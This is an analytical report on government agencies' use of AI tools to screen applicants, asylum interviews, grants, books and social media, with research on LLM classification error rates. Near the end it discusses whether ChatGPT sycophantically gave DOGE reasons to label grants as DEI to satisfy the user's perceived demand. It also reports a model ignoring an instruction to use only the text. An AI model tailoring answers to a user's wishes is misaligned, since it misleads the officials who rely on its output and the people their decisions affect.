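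The tool may not have been a language model. The Daily Beast calls it an artificial intelligence tool, and The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* uses a similar term. Wilkins, in *ICE's AI Tool Has Been a Complete Disaster*, calls it "an untested large language model" but gives no source. The reported mistakes look more like those of a keyword search for "officer". An LLM asked to find former police officers would usually distinguish them from compliance staff, although a careless prompt could produce the same mistakes. Until ICE describes the system, the case is evidence about automated screening in general but is weak evidence of how often LLMs err.

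The scale of the error is also in dispute. The officials told NBC that the tool had classified most new applicants as experienced officers, but they could not say how many of those applicants lacked such experience. Many of the classifications could have been correct, because the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, expects more than 85% of the new hires to be experienced. The department told The Daily Beast that the error had affected 200 of its 12,000 hires, and that all 200 then reported to the academy for full training. It denied that anyone had gone on enforcement duty without the right training and credentials.

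One of NBC's sources, an official, said ICE had met its target on paper but did not put 10,000 new officers on the street in 2025 because it had to retrain misclassified recruits. That would be a larger problem, since taking 200 away from 12,000 would leave well over 10,000. Both accounts could still be true if many other recruits were in training at the end of the year, or if the 12,000 includes later hires. Nobody outside the department appears to have done a count.

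ICE noticed the mistake in mid-autumn, more than a month into the hiring surge, and began reviewing résumés by hand. Both officials said that field offices train new officers further, so the affected recruits had probably received some training beyond the online course. The tool was at most one cause of poor preparation. In December 2026 the department's inspector general found that ICE had hired and trained officers too quickly and abandoned long-standing training safeguards, according to ABC News' *Watchdog finds ICE 'weakened officer readiness' by sharply cutting training* (2026).

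### Asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

Caseworkers at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decide asylum claims based partly on interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. The department has introduced two LLM tools to save them time. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the transcript. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the countries people have fled. Neither tool recommends an outcome, but both affect what caseworkers read before they decide.

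The Home Office tested its tools against a comparison group before general use, unlike DOGE at the VA. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots run between May and December 2024. The summary tool's pilot had two eight-week phases. Sixty caseworkers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it in each. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. For the search tool, 50 users logged 270 cases and 30 non-users logged 214.

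Caseworkers with the summary tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Quality checkers examined a sample of decisions from each pilot and approved a similar proportion in both groups. These findings are useful but fairly weak, because the department chose offices that happened to be available and the caseworkers reported their own times. The numbers were also too small for the department to test properly whether results differed between groups of claimants.

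The finding on quality has a more serious problem. Specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead in the ordinary way. The pilot therefore did not test how bad summaries affect caseworkers' decisions.

In the evaluation's survey, about six of the 26 respondents were not fully confident in the summaries, a result critics often cite as 23% of users. The more informative complaint is that the summaries gave no references to the transcript. The designers left these out to keep the pilot simple, so a caseworker who doubts a statement has to search for its source. References would help less with omissions, because a fact missing from the summary would have no reference to follow.

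### What happened after the pilot

The search tool reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and the summary tool followed in April 2026, according to the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group, which campaigns on digital rights and wants both tools suspended, says the underlying model is OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a member of Parliament asked about error rates that April, *Asylum*, the minister's written answer (Norris, 2026), gave only the figures from the 2024 pilot. The summary tool went into operation a week later. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He said they could report errors in the search tool to a dedicated inbox, and that the department was setting up a similar arrangement for the summaries.

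Later checks gave worse results than the pilot. Home Office specialists examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed a first assessment, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) puts the number of failures at 45. At a second stage, the specialists failed 30 of the 56 summaries they examined.

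The Home Office has not made clear how the two stages relate, so the true error rate is hard to determine. Open Rights Group treats the 30 failures as 15% of the whole sample, which would be reasonable if the second stage examined the doubtful summaries more closely. If the specialists drew the 56 from summaries that had passed, at least 75 of the 203 were faulty, or 37%. All these rates are above the pilot's 9%. But the specialists may have applied a stricter standard than in 2024, and it is unclear whether they picked the summaries at random.

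The sample also covered only about 0.3% of the 70,000 cases that Open Rights Group estimates the department processed in those months. Even at the pilot's error rate, 70,000 summaries would include about 6,300 faulty ones, and specialists no longer screen them all first. The search tool has had even less checking. Norris said in April that specialists were still testing it, but by August another minister had confirmed that this testing had stopped.

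A faulty summary does less harm if the caseworker also reads the transcript properly. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers don't have to check the outputs against the original. Norris says they must read all the evidence, but they could do that without comparing the transcript with the summary. Some of the 23 minutes saved may come from reading the transcript less closely. But some may come from caseworkers getting back into a familiar file faster, since users told the evaluators that the summary worked as a refresher.

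The Home Office told WIRED that its tools "do not make decisions on claims" and that caseworkers cannot use them in isolation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). In the pilot interviews, none of the 11 users of the summary tool felt it had influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of this, particularly when the summary left out a fact and they never saw it. The independent borders inspector, who had earlier found one of the tools uneven in "effectiveness and reliability", has asked Open Rights Group for more information but has not confirmed an inspection.

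It is also unclear whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. Open Rights Group calculates that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% below the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staffing and the mix of cases could explain changes of that size, so the figures don't show that the tools slowed decisions. But they suggest that time saved on one task in a pilot doesn't reliably predict the output of the whole system.

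### AI interviews for federal jobs

In September 2026 the US government began using AI at an earlier stage of hiring, the first interview. The pilot covers applicants to Tech Force, which recruits private-sector technology workers into two-year government posts. AI agents ask standardised questions, record the answers and summarise them for hiring managers, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*. CodeSignal supplies the platform. A week earlier, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, had issued a memo encouraging agencies to use AI in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) describes the memo as making it easier to get past stricter risk rules.

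Neither the government nor the company appears to have published any test of how accurately the system summarises interviews. CodeSignal has published results for the separate skill tests it runs for Tech Force. Its *How OPM is replacing self-reported skills with technical skill assessments* reports that about 80% of candidates who passed the test went on to pass a screening interview, and about 55% of those then passed a technical interview, so roughly 44% of those who passed the test passed both interviews. This is a rough measure of precision for a different product, and it does not measure how many capable people failed the test. To find out how many capable applicants the AI interviews rate poorly, the government would have to give some low-rated applicants a second interview with a person.

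The design has an advantage over the asylum summaries in that all applicants answer the same questions, and a manager who doubts a summary can check it against a recording of what the applicant said. Managers may not do so when there are many applicants.

### Who could notice the errors, and who bore the cost?

Some of these errors were much easier to find than others. The repeated $34 million was visible at a glance in a spreadsheet, and a personnel officer can tell in a minute or two whether a résumé describes police work. Finding an omission in an asylum summary requires reading the transcript, which uses up the time the summary was meant to save. Agencies gain most from summarising long files, but mistakes in those summaries are also the hardest to catch.

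Someone also needs a reason to look for errors. VA contractors had one, and they also had unusual access because Lavingia published a version of his code in late March 2025. Some wrote to him to find out how to protect their contracts or why they had lost them. ICE recruits whom the tool wrongly classified as experienced got a shorter course and had little reason to complain. Asylum seekers have the strongest motive and know best what they said, but the Home Office does not tell them that a model has summarised their interview. They can correct the interview record, as Illingworth notes, but they cannot see the summary. The Home Office has also refused to release the prompt.

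The tools' errors mostly put people other than those who chose them at risk. If the VA had acted on the ceiling-lift flag, the maintenance company would have lost income, and patients and nurses would have risked injury. ICE had to pay for retraining, but any poorly prepared officer who reached the field mainly endangered colleagues and the people he arrested. An asylum seeker may be sent back to persecution because a caseworker relied on a summary that left out the central fact of her claim. She can usually appeal a refusal, but unless someone tells her about the summary, neither she nor her lawyer will know to ask what it omitted.

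## Are agencies using models to screen people and texts for political content?

Some agencies are, though the evidence that they use LLMs is uneven. It is strongest in education, where a school district in Iowa and public universities in Texas have used a model to check books or course material. The US health department uses AI, probably including an LLM, to check grants for DEI and "gender ideology". In the largest program, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) review noncitizens' social media. The program's criteria are openly political and both departments have bought AI software, but the main lawsuit against the program doesn't describe any of that software as an LLM.

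### The test for noncitizens

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to ensure that noncitizens in the country "do not bear hostile attitudes" toward its citizens, culture, government, institutions or founding principles. A second order, nine days later, told agencies to use every legal tool, including removal from the country, against people who commit unlawful antisemitic harassment or violence. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The United Auto Workers (UAW), which also represents about 120,000 people in higher education, is suing both departments alongside two other unions. The complaint is one side's version, but much of it quotes government documents and sworn testimony.

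The State Department instructed its consular officers, who decide visa applications, in a series of cables. One, dated February 28, 2025, was titled "Catch and Revoke", which became the name of an initiative to find visa holders already in the country and cancel their visas. A March 25 cable required social media checks on some applicants for student and exchange visas, including those who had held such visas in the United States between October 7, 2023 and August 31, 2024, a period that covers the campus protests over Gaza. In June the department extended the checks to all student and exchange applicants and told officers to look for "hostile attitudes" in a person's whole online presence. In December it added applicants for skilled-worker visas.

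The two sides disagree about how far these instructions go. The government's main brief, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, 2026), points out that the March cable treats posts only as possible signs of ineligibility. The cable also reminds officers that they can't revoke a visa on suspicion alone. That is a fair reading of the March cable, but the June cable, as the unions quote it, encourages officers to consider refusing people whose posts show "political activism" even if the posts might not make them ineligible under the statute's security grounds.

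DHS applies a similar test through US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides on green cards, work permits and citizenship. In April 2025 USCIS began counting antisemitic activity on social media against applicants, and in August it announced that it would do the same for "anti-American" ideologies. Under guidance from March 2026, which the complaint describes based on a New York Times report, officers must treat a history of supporting anti-American views as "overwhelmingly negative". The accompanying examples include a post with the words "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine".

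All of these criteria were given as instructions, and officials have acted on them publicly. In October 2025 the State Department revoked six people's visas over comments about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and posted examples of the comments on X.

### People or software?

Human analysts did the best-documented screening. In an earlier lawsuit by the American Association of University Professors, immigration officials testified about a "Tiger Team" of analysts at ICE. Their superiors gave them thousands of names to look up. The analysts searched social media and other public sources, wrote reports on individuals and sent some to the State Department. The report on Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, concluded that he "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". The State Department revoked his visa, and immigration agents arrested him outside his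 home.

These reviewers had no fixed standard either. John Armstrong, the senior official in the State Department's consular bureau, testified that he could not remember any concrete guidance on what counts as antisemitism. He thought calling Israel an "apartheid state" or calling for an arms embargo against it could count as support for terrorism. A model given the same instructions would have had no more guidance than the reviewers did.

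The evidence that AI was used comes mostly from the press. In March 2025 Axios, citing senior State Department officials, reported that Catch and Revoke included "AI-assisted reviews" of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. A month later, NBC News reported that a DHS task force was using software to search the histories of about 1.5 million foreign students. As described in the complaint, neither report specifies whether the software summarised posts, scored them or only found them.

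In its brief, the government neither confirms nor denies using AI. It refers to what the program "supposedly" does and says that repeating the unions' allegations is not an admission. It does state outright that no surveillance technology or screening program identified the three permanent residents whose cases the unions describe. This is consistent with the testimony that the Tiger Team started from a list of names. Software could still have contributed to that list or to later cases.

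The unions also argue that the government must be using automated tools because agents couldn't read the posts of millions of people by hand. This argument works for only some parts of the program. USCIS reported 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year, about 50 per working day, which a modest office could do without AI. But no staff could check the posts of 1.5 million students by hand, or those of the 55 million people who hold US visas.

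The unions and the government disagree about whether anyone is checking the posts of all 55 million visa holders. In August 2025 the State Department announced that every visa holder is subject to "continuous vetting", which the unions take to include social media. The government replies that news reports misread the announcement. It notes that the department was still adding skilled workers to its social media checks that December, which would make little sense if the checks already covered everyone. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because the December change concerned visa applicants, and the department could look at existing holders' public posts without asking them for anything.

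USCIS will need to handle far more posts in future. In February 2026 the administration approved a plan to collect every social media username applicants have used in the past five years. The official estimate is about 3.5 million respondents, nearly 280 times the number of checks USCIS completed in 2025.

### The tools the unions name

The UAW complaint includes a list, based mostly on procurement records, of products the departments have held licences for. The descriptions below come from the makers' marketing, government documents and press reports that the complaint quotes.

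| Product | Agency | What it is said to do |
|---|---|---|
| SocialNet (ShadowDragon) | State Department, ICE | Searches data from more than 100 social networking sites |
| ONYX (Fivecast) | ICE, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Transportation Security Administration | Tracks "sentiment and emotion", detects keywords and logos, rates a person's risk |
| Babel X (Babel Street) | State Department, DHS | Searches social media and message boards continuously for new material about a person |
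| Skopenow | State Department, ICE, CBP | Compiles a report on a person, with posts picked out by keyword |
| Dataminr | State Department, CBP | Monitors social media and news |
| NexusXplore | DHS | Collects and analyses public data for security risks |
| Tangles (Penlink) | ICE | Analyses the sentiment of posts, identifies faces, keeps watch lists |
| Zignal Labs | ICE | Uses machine learning on over 8 billion posts a day |

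Several of these functions, such as keyword matching, are older than LLMs. Sentiment analysis usually means scoring how positive or negative a text's wording is, which is a poor measure of its politics. A student mourning relatives killed in a war will write very negative posts without being hostile to anyone in the United States. Some of the makers may have added LLMs to their products, but these descriptions don't show that they have.

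A licence also doesn't show what an agency used a product for. ICE's latest Skopenow contract ended in July 2025, and DHS lists no active contract for Babel X, although it still includes the product among its AI tools. The unions allege in their complaint that the government is using "these or other similar" technologies, conceding that they don't know which ones. In October 2025 ICE asked companies how they would staff two teams of analysts to search social media and how they would use AI to help, which suggests the agency still expected people to do much of the work.

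The unions allege that automated tools flag more lawful speech than human readers would, because software has trouble with nuance and context. They make this claim "on information and belief", meaning they think it is true but can't yet prove it. The claim is plausible for keyword and sentiment tools but less obvious for a good LLM. The human standard Armstrong described was also already very broad.

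Scale is a better reason for concern, because when a tool screens many people and few of them fit the target, most of its flags can be wrong. If one in a thousand of 1.5 million students had endorsed terrorism, a tool that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 16,300 flags. About 15,000 of those would be wrong. These rates are hypothetical, because no agency has published any for this program.

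### The government's defence and the October ruling

The government asked the court to dismiss the case without deciding whether the screening is lawful. It argued that the unions had combined public statements, news reports and a few enforcement actions, taken by different agencies using different technologies for different purposes, and called the result a program. It also argued that immigration law requires such challenges to go through the immigration courts first, and that the unions had not shown a concrete injury.

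The factual part of this defence has some force. According to the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, the complaint described no immigration benefit that USCIS had refused because of a social media check, and no immigration action that resulted from ICE's planned use of surveillance tools to generate leads. But the absence of examples is hard to interpret, because an applicant can report that she was denied a green card over a post only if someone tells her that was the reason. The brief also addressed an earlier version of the complaint. The unions filed the expanded version, which included the green card guidance, on May 14, 2026, and the government's reply of the same date, *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), still addressed the earlier one.

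The unions relied largely on surveys of their members for evidence of injury. Of the 257 noncitizens who answered the UAW's survey, 217 had changed what they did on social media because of the program, as had 43 of 54 at the American Federation of Teachers. Worried members were probably more likely to answer, so the shares among all noncitizen members may be much lower. Still, hundreds of people deleted posts, locked accounts or stopped writing about certain subjects. The effect doesn't depend on whether an LLM, a sentiment-scoring tool or an analyst reviews the posts. It may not even require the posts to be reviewed, because USCIS had announced that its vetting "never stops" and that "EVERYONE should be on notice".

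On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed the case to go forward, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions. Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, calls it the unions' first major ruling. The unions still have to prove that the program works as they describe, because a court deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that plausible allegations are true. In practice, the ruling may matter for any documents that come out as a result, as the ChatGPT prompt did in the humanities lawsuit.

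### Why "hostile attitudes" is a hard test to apply

Suppose a student on a visa writes, "This government is a disgrace. Jefferson would be ashamed of it." On July 4, another posts a photograph of a prison captioned "Happy birthday, land of the free."

A factual test, such as whether a post names a US president, is easy to apply. Only the first post names one. Two officers would agree on that, a model would almost always agree with them, and pointing to the word "Jefferson" could correct anyone who got it wrong.

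Whether the first post shows a hostile attitude toward the country's government, institutions or founding principles depends partly on what "government" means. If it means the people now in office, the post is certainly hostile to it. If it means the constitutional system, the post may defend it, since the writer appeals to a founder against the current administration. The order lists both the government and the founding principles, but doesn't say what an officer should do when someone invokes one against the other.

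The second post contains no hostile words, so a keyword search would not flag it, and a simple sentiment tool might score it as cheerful. A reader who sees the photograph will notice the irony, which could express contempt for the United States, or anger about prisons from someone who wants the country to live up to its own slogan. Many Americans post the same thing every year. An officer might look at the student's other posts to decide, and a second officer might read the same posts and disagree.

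An LLM could make the results more uniform, because one model with one prompt would replace hundreds of officers. But the model would be applying a reading of the phrase that nobody had chosen. If an official changed "hostile to" to "critical of" in the prompt, the first student's label might well change. As with DEI, the agency would also have no agreed answers to measure the model's accuracy against.

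A narrower criterion would help more than a better model. "Calls for violence against US officials" still has hard cases, but it plainly excludes both posts. Examples help too, and USCIS has given its officers some. One is a post that says "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine", and an officer or a model can easily recognise that post or something close to it. But the post doesn't mention the United States. Examples like this make the test easier to apply by replacing the question of whether the writer is hostile to America with a list of disfavoured opinions.

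### Grants at the health and transportation departments

The Administration for Children and Families, the part of the health department that funds programs such as Head Start and foster care, has the two tools already mentioned for finding grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders. Wired reported in early 2026 that Palantir and a start-up called Credal AI supplied the tools, and that the targets included "gender ideology" as well as DEI. According to the department's AI inventory, which Wired drew on, the grants tool reads application files and produces initial flags, and staff then do the final review.

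The department's own account confirms the use of AI to apply a political criterion, which has not been established for the visa program. The grants tool probably uses an LLM, because Credal connects commercial LLMs to an organisation's documents. It is less clear what type of AI was used for the job descriptions. The wording of the prompts and the share of flags that staff overturn are not public, and it is unclear how many grants were lost because of a flag.

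The prompt's wording matters a great deal for this kind of grant. An application to run a shelter for homeless teenagers might mention, in describing who needs a bed, that some of them left home after telling their parents they were gay or transgender. A model asked whether the application promotes gender ideology should probably not flag it, but a model asked whether it relates to the subject, which is how the humanities prompt was worded for DEI, would flag it. A reviewer in the program office could correct this if she has time to read the application and feels free to disagree.

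The Transportation Department screens grant applicants for links to potential foreign adversaries, which is different from screening for political content. Graham (2026), in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*, reports that the department is deepening its background checks on people and organisations that apply for research grants, and using AI to look for these links. The kind of AI is unclear. It could be an LLM that reads publications, or only software that matches names across databases.

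Checking for a link to a foreign government is closer to a factual test than checking for an attitude. A researcher wrongly flagged for holding a post at a Chinese military university can answer with his employment record, provided that someone tells him about the flag. The likely errors are also more ordinary, such as confusing two scientists who share a common name. But officials still have to judge how much of a link is too much. If they count a paper written ten years ago with a colleague in Shanghai, the check will flag mainly researchers of Chinese origin, whatever their loyalties.

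### Library books in Iowa and courses in Texas

In 2023 Iowa passed a law that required schools to remove library books containing descriptions or depictions of a sex act. Officials in the Mason City school district thought they could not read every book in time. They listed books that people had often challenged elsewhere and asked ChatGPT whether each one contained a description or depiction of a sex act. The district pulled 19 titles from its shelves, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

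The district openly explained its use of ChatGPT, so an LLM's role is not in doubt here. The law was politically contested, but the question was much more factual than one about "hostile attitudes", and a librarian could settle most cases by finding the relevant page. The evidence was weak because the district gave ChatGPT a book's title and not its text, so the answer depended on what the model had learned about the book in training. For a frequently challenged book, that would include much argument over whether it was obscene. When the magazine Popular Science asked which of the 19 books contained explicit or sexual scenes, ChatGPT named only four. The magazine worded its question differently, so this is not a clean test of consistency, but a school board would hardly expect the change in wording to clear most of the books.

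Public universities in Texas began reviewing how their courses deal with race and gender in 2025, under pressure from state politicians. The Texas Tribune reported late that year that the Texas A&M University System was testing an AI tool, based on OpenAI's services, to search course material. An official asked it how many courses at one campus discussed feminism, and got a different number each time she rephrased the question. The system said that people, not software, would decide what to do about any course. At Texas State University, according to the same report, administrators encouraged teachers to use an AI writing assistant to rid course descriptions of language that seemed to advocate a position.

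The A&M official's experience is limited but unusually direct evidence, because she was using the tool inside the institution and checking it before relying on it. It also shows that a count can look more reliable than it is. "Discusses feminism" might cover a course on feminist theory, a history course with one week on the suffrage movement, or a literature course that assigns Virginia Woolf. If she had asked only once, she would have had a single figure to give her colleagues and no reason to doubt it. In the Texas State case, by contrast, the model helped to rewrite the texts. A teacher who expects a machine to search for certain words has a reason to remove them, and may do so without changing the course itself.

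### The loyalty question for federal jobs

In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management introduced an essay question for applicants for federal jobs. It asked how they would "help advance the President’s Executive Orders and policy priorities" in the job, and asked them to name one or two that were significant to them. Unions sued that November, calling it a loyalty test. On September 11, 2026, Judge George O'Toole in Massachusetts suspended its use until further order (Bracken, 2026, *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications*). He thought the unions would probably show that the government has no legitimate interest in the political beliefs of applicants for civil service jobs. He also accepted that one worker had reasonably understood the question as asking for her political views.

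There is no evidence that a model read the answers. Bracken describes a dispute about the question itself. The harm the judge recognised arose when an applicant had to answer it, before anyone read the answer. The AI interviews that the government began piloting in the same month are separate from the essays.

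## How often do models misclassify, and why?

None of the US agencies described so far appears to have published an error rate for a language model it uses to sort files. Researchers have measured such rates on similar tasks, mostly in social science, where LLMs now do much of the text labelling. The results vary widely. Current models make almost no mistakes when extracting a fact stated plainly in a short text, but when they label texts for a contested concept, replacing one published definition with another can change about half the labels.

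### Wrong conclusions from labelled text

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, took 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They ran 18 models on the tasks with several prompts each and collected 13 million labels. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. When a model's labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels, they counted it as "LLM hacking". The term comes from "p-hacking", the practice of trying out analyses until one gives a publishable result, but "LLM hacking" also covers honest mistakes.

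The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. Random labels would have done so about 53% of the time, so the smallest models were hardly better than chance. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and where there was a real difference, they missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. The overall figure is an average over these two kinds of case. The rate of wrong conclusions also depended on the task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology.

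These figures differ from error rates for single files, because a model can be right about most files and still give a false picture of a group. Suppose two administrations each awarded 1,000 grants, and 100 from each meet some criterion. A model finds all 200 but also wrongly flags 100 of the first administration's grants and none of the second's. It is right on 95% of the files, yet an official who relied on it would report that the first administration had funded twice as many such projects. Baumann and colleagues saw similar results. On one task, some set-ups scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still gave the wrong conclusion half the time.

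Baumann and colleagues also examined deliberate manipulation. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one, and for 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. An official who wanted a particular figure could therefore try prompts until one produced it, and nobody could tell afterwards without a record of the discarded attempts. More detailed prompts hardly reduced the risk on average. Prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation, which was itself only about 15% of the total.

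The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so the models mostly faced cases that people found clear. That made the test too easy, because an agency also has to handle borderline cases.

### Where current models do well

*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in October 2026 on short descriptions of people. Each model labelled a person's occupation correctly at least 99.9% of the time when the text stated it, and 94% to 100% of the time when the text only implied it. To make the task harder, Wang and Song gave the people celebrities' names and false biographies, so that a famous actor might appear as a plumber in Winnipeg. No model replaced the stated job with the celebrity's real one.

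An error like the repeated $34 million at the Department of Veterans Affairs is therefore probably less likely today, if the model's text contains the right figure. But Wang and Song's texts were only a sentence or two long, so their results are weak evidence of how well models can find one important sentence in a 50-page asylum transcript.

Accuracy is lower when the categories require judgement. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports 90.8% accuracy for a model trained specifically for the task. In *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), an automated system sorted education research grants into theoretical, practical and balanced projects. Reviewers accepted 139 (92.7%) of 150 labels that the system had assigned with high confidence. They checked the system's labels instead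 of choosing their own, which usually makes a system look more accurate.

### How a looser question lowers precision

Precision depends on how broad the question is as well as how rare the target is. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 files, of which 100 meet its criterion. A model catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 90 (10%) of the other 900. Then suppose the official asks a looser question, such as "does this relate at all?", and the model wrongly flags 540 (60%) of the 900.

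| | Stricter question | Looser question |
|---|---|---|
| Files that meet the criterion and get a flag | 90 | 90 |
| Other files that get a flag | 90 | 540 |
| Total flags | 180 | 630 |
| Precision | 50% | about 14% |

If *p* is the share of files that meet the criterion, *s* the share of those the model catches, and *f* the share of the rest it wrongly flags, then precision is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). To reach 90% precision in this example, the agency would have to reduce *f* to about 1.1%.

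The model flags 63% of all files with the looser question. By the rough estimate above, ChatGPT flagged a similar share of the humanities grants it was given, but nobody has established how many of those grants met the terms of President Trump's order.

Many of the 540 wrong flags may be correct answers to the looser question, as with the humanities prompt, so using a more capable model would not remove them.

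### Undefined criteria

Experts define common political terms in different ways, and a model's labels change with the definition. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 3,249 texts with five published definitions of a protest. Depending on the definition, Claude Sonnet 5 counted between 8.8% and 72.0% of the texts as protests. One text described about a dozen people outside a high school who wanted a school board member to resign. All three models counted it as a protest under a definition that requires at least three participants, but not under one that requires at least 50.

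Mamaev and colleagues also reworded some definitions without changing what they required, to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of its wording. Swapping one protest definition for another changed 40% to 47% of the labels, depending on the model, while rewording changed only 6% to 12%. They found the same pattern for terrorism, assassination, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news, though the size of the gap varied. They had chosen the protest texts to include hard cases, so an ordinary mix of files would probably show smaller effects. For hate speech, where they drew texts at random and few qualified under any definition, swapping definitions changed only 3% to 5% of the labels.

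These results are partly reassuring because they show that current models can apply a written rule. But if an agency writes no rule, the model still assigns labels, and a different reading of a contested concept could change a large share of them.

A prompt's style seems to matter less than its rule, for example whether the test is "relates at all to DEI" or "provides or advances DEI". *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes an experiment by other researchers in which 100 versions of a prompt, ranging from 32 terse words to 563 words of mock Shakespeare, made little difference to a model's ratings.

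A model may also fail to follow a definition that conflicts with the label's usual meaning. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) switched definitions between labels, so that a word such as "rally" came with the definition of another kind of protest. The small model Mistral-7B followed the supplied definition for 11% of the protest texts and the original meaning for 56%. Further training on labelled examples strengthened its tendency to use the original meaning.

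Mishra and colleagues used small, older models for this test, and no agency would scramble its definitions on purpose. But an agency that defined "DEI" unusually narrowly would face a milder form of the same risk. It could check by replacing the term with a neutral label, such as "category A", and seeing whether the flags change.

### Yes-or-no answers

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that models tended to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions in English, whereas people who take surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. He gave five models nine tasks on legal texts, first as a neutral choice, such as whether a clause was "valid" or "void", and then as a yes-or-no question. The models chose the second option between 31% and 203% more often when it was worded as "no". GPT-4o chose it 1,265 times out of 3,394 in the neutral form and 2,145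 times in the yes-or-no form. Most of the models also favoured "no" when Braun asked whether they disagreed with a statement, although "no" then meant the reverse.

Braun found no consistent direction in German or Polish, and his models are now old. Still, his results count against the simplest explanation of the humanities flags, that yes-or-no questions tend to elicit a "yes", but confirm that the form of a question affects the answer. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found the same for models' answers to a political questionnaire.

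The lack of an option for unclear cases is probably a bigger drawback. Mamaev and colleagues let their models answer "indeterminate" when a text lacked the information a definition required. Under one strict definition of protest, the model Gemma 4 labelled 9.1% of the texts as protests and 63.2% as indeterminate. If it had been limited to yes or no, the share of protests could have been anywhere from 9.1% to 72.3%. An agency that requires a yes or no should therefore state in the prompt which answer applies when the file lacks the necessary information.

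### Missing context

Wang and Song gave models texts that contained no information about a person's work, age or country. The prompt told the models to use only the text and to say they could not determine a label if the text did not support one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash said this every time for those three questions. GPT-5.6 Luna often drew on what it had learned in training. Told only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and has a vegetable garden, it labelled her occupation as entertainment. It gave the real occupation for 17% of the celebrities and never did so for matched invented names.

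Of Luna's labels that had no support in the file, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so an agency that checked them against outside facts would have approved nearly all of them.

Most people who apply for benefits are not famous, but many universities, companies and campaign groups are. If a grant description has little detail, a model could fill the gaps with what it has learned about the applicant, though Wang and Song tested only individuals. In their tests, adding a sentence warning that the person might merely share a celebrity's name eliminated the effect, as did replacing the name with a placeholder. However, the warning also lowered Luna's accuracy in reading a person's stated gender from 86% to 78%.

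Models also have difficulty with short texts that contain no famous names. In the study of education grants, 18.6% of abstracts with fewer than 100 words needed a second look, compared with 9.4% of longer ones. Length alone may not explain this, since short abstracts could differ in other ways. At Veterans Affairs, the model received too little text because the software cut contracts off after the first few pages.

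### Did ChatGPT give DOGE the answers it wanted?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. McMahon suggested it as an explanation in her ruling on the humanities grants. She wrote that it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied those reasons "simply in order to satisfy the user's perceived demand". Her evidence was that so many of the rationales contained no reasoning.

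This hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A very broad question and an instruction to explain every answer could together produce the same empty rationales. Fox's prompt also left out what the answers were for and included an instruction to respond factually.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for calling an answer sycophantic: the user gives a cue, the answer shifts towards it, and the answer gets worse as a result. Many of the humanities rationales were certainly bad, but it is doubtful whether Fox gave a cue. It is also unknown whether the answers shifted, because nobody has compared them with those ChatGPT would have given without a cue.

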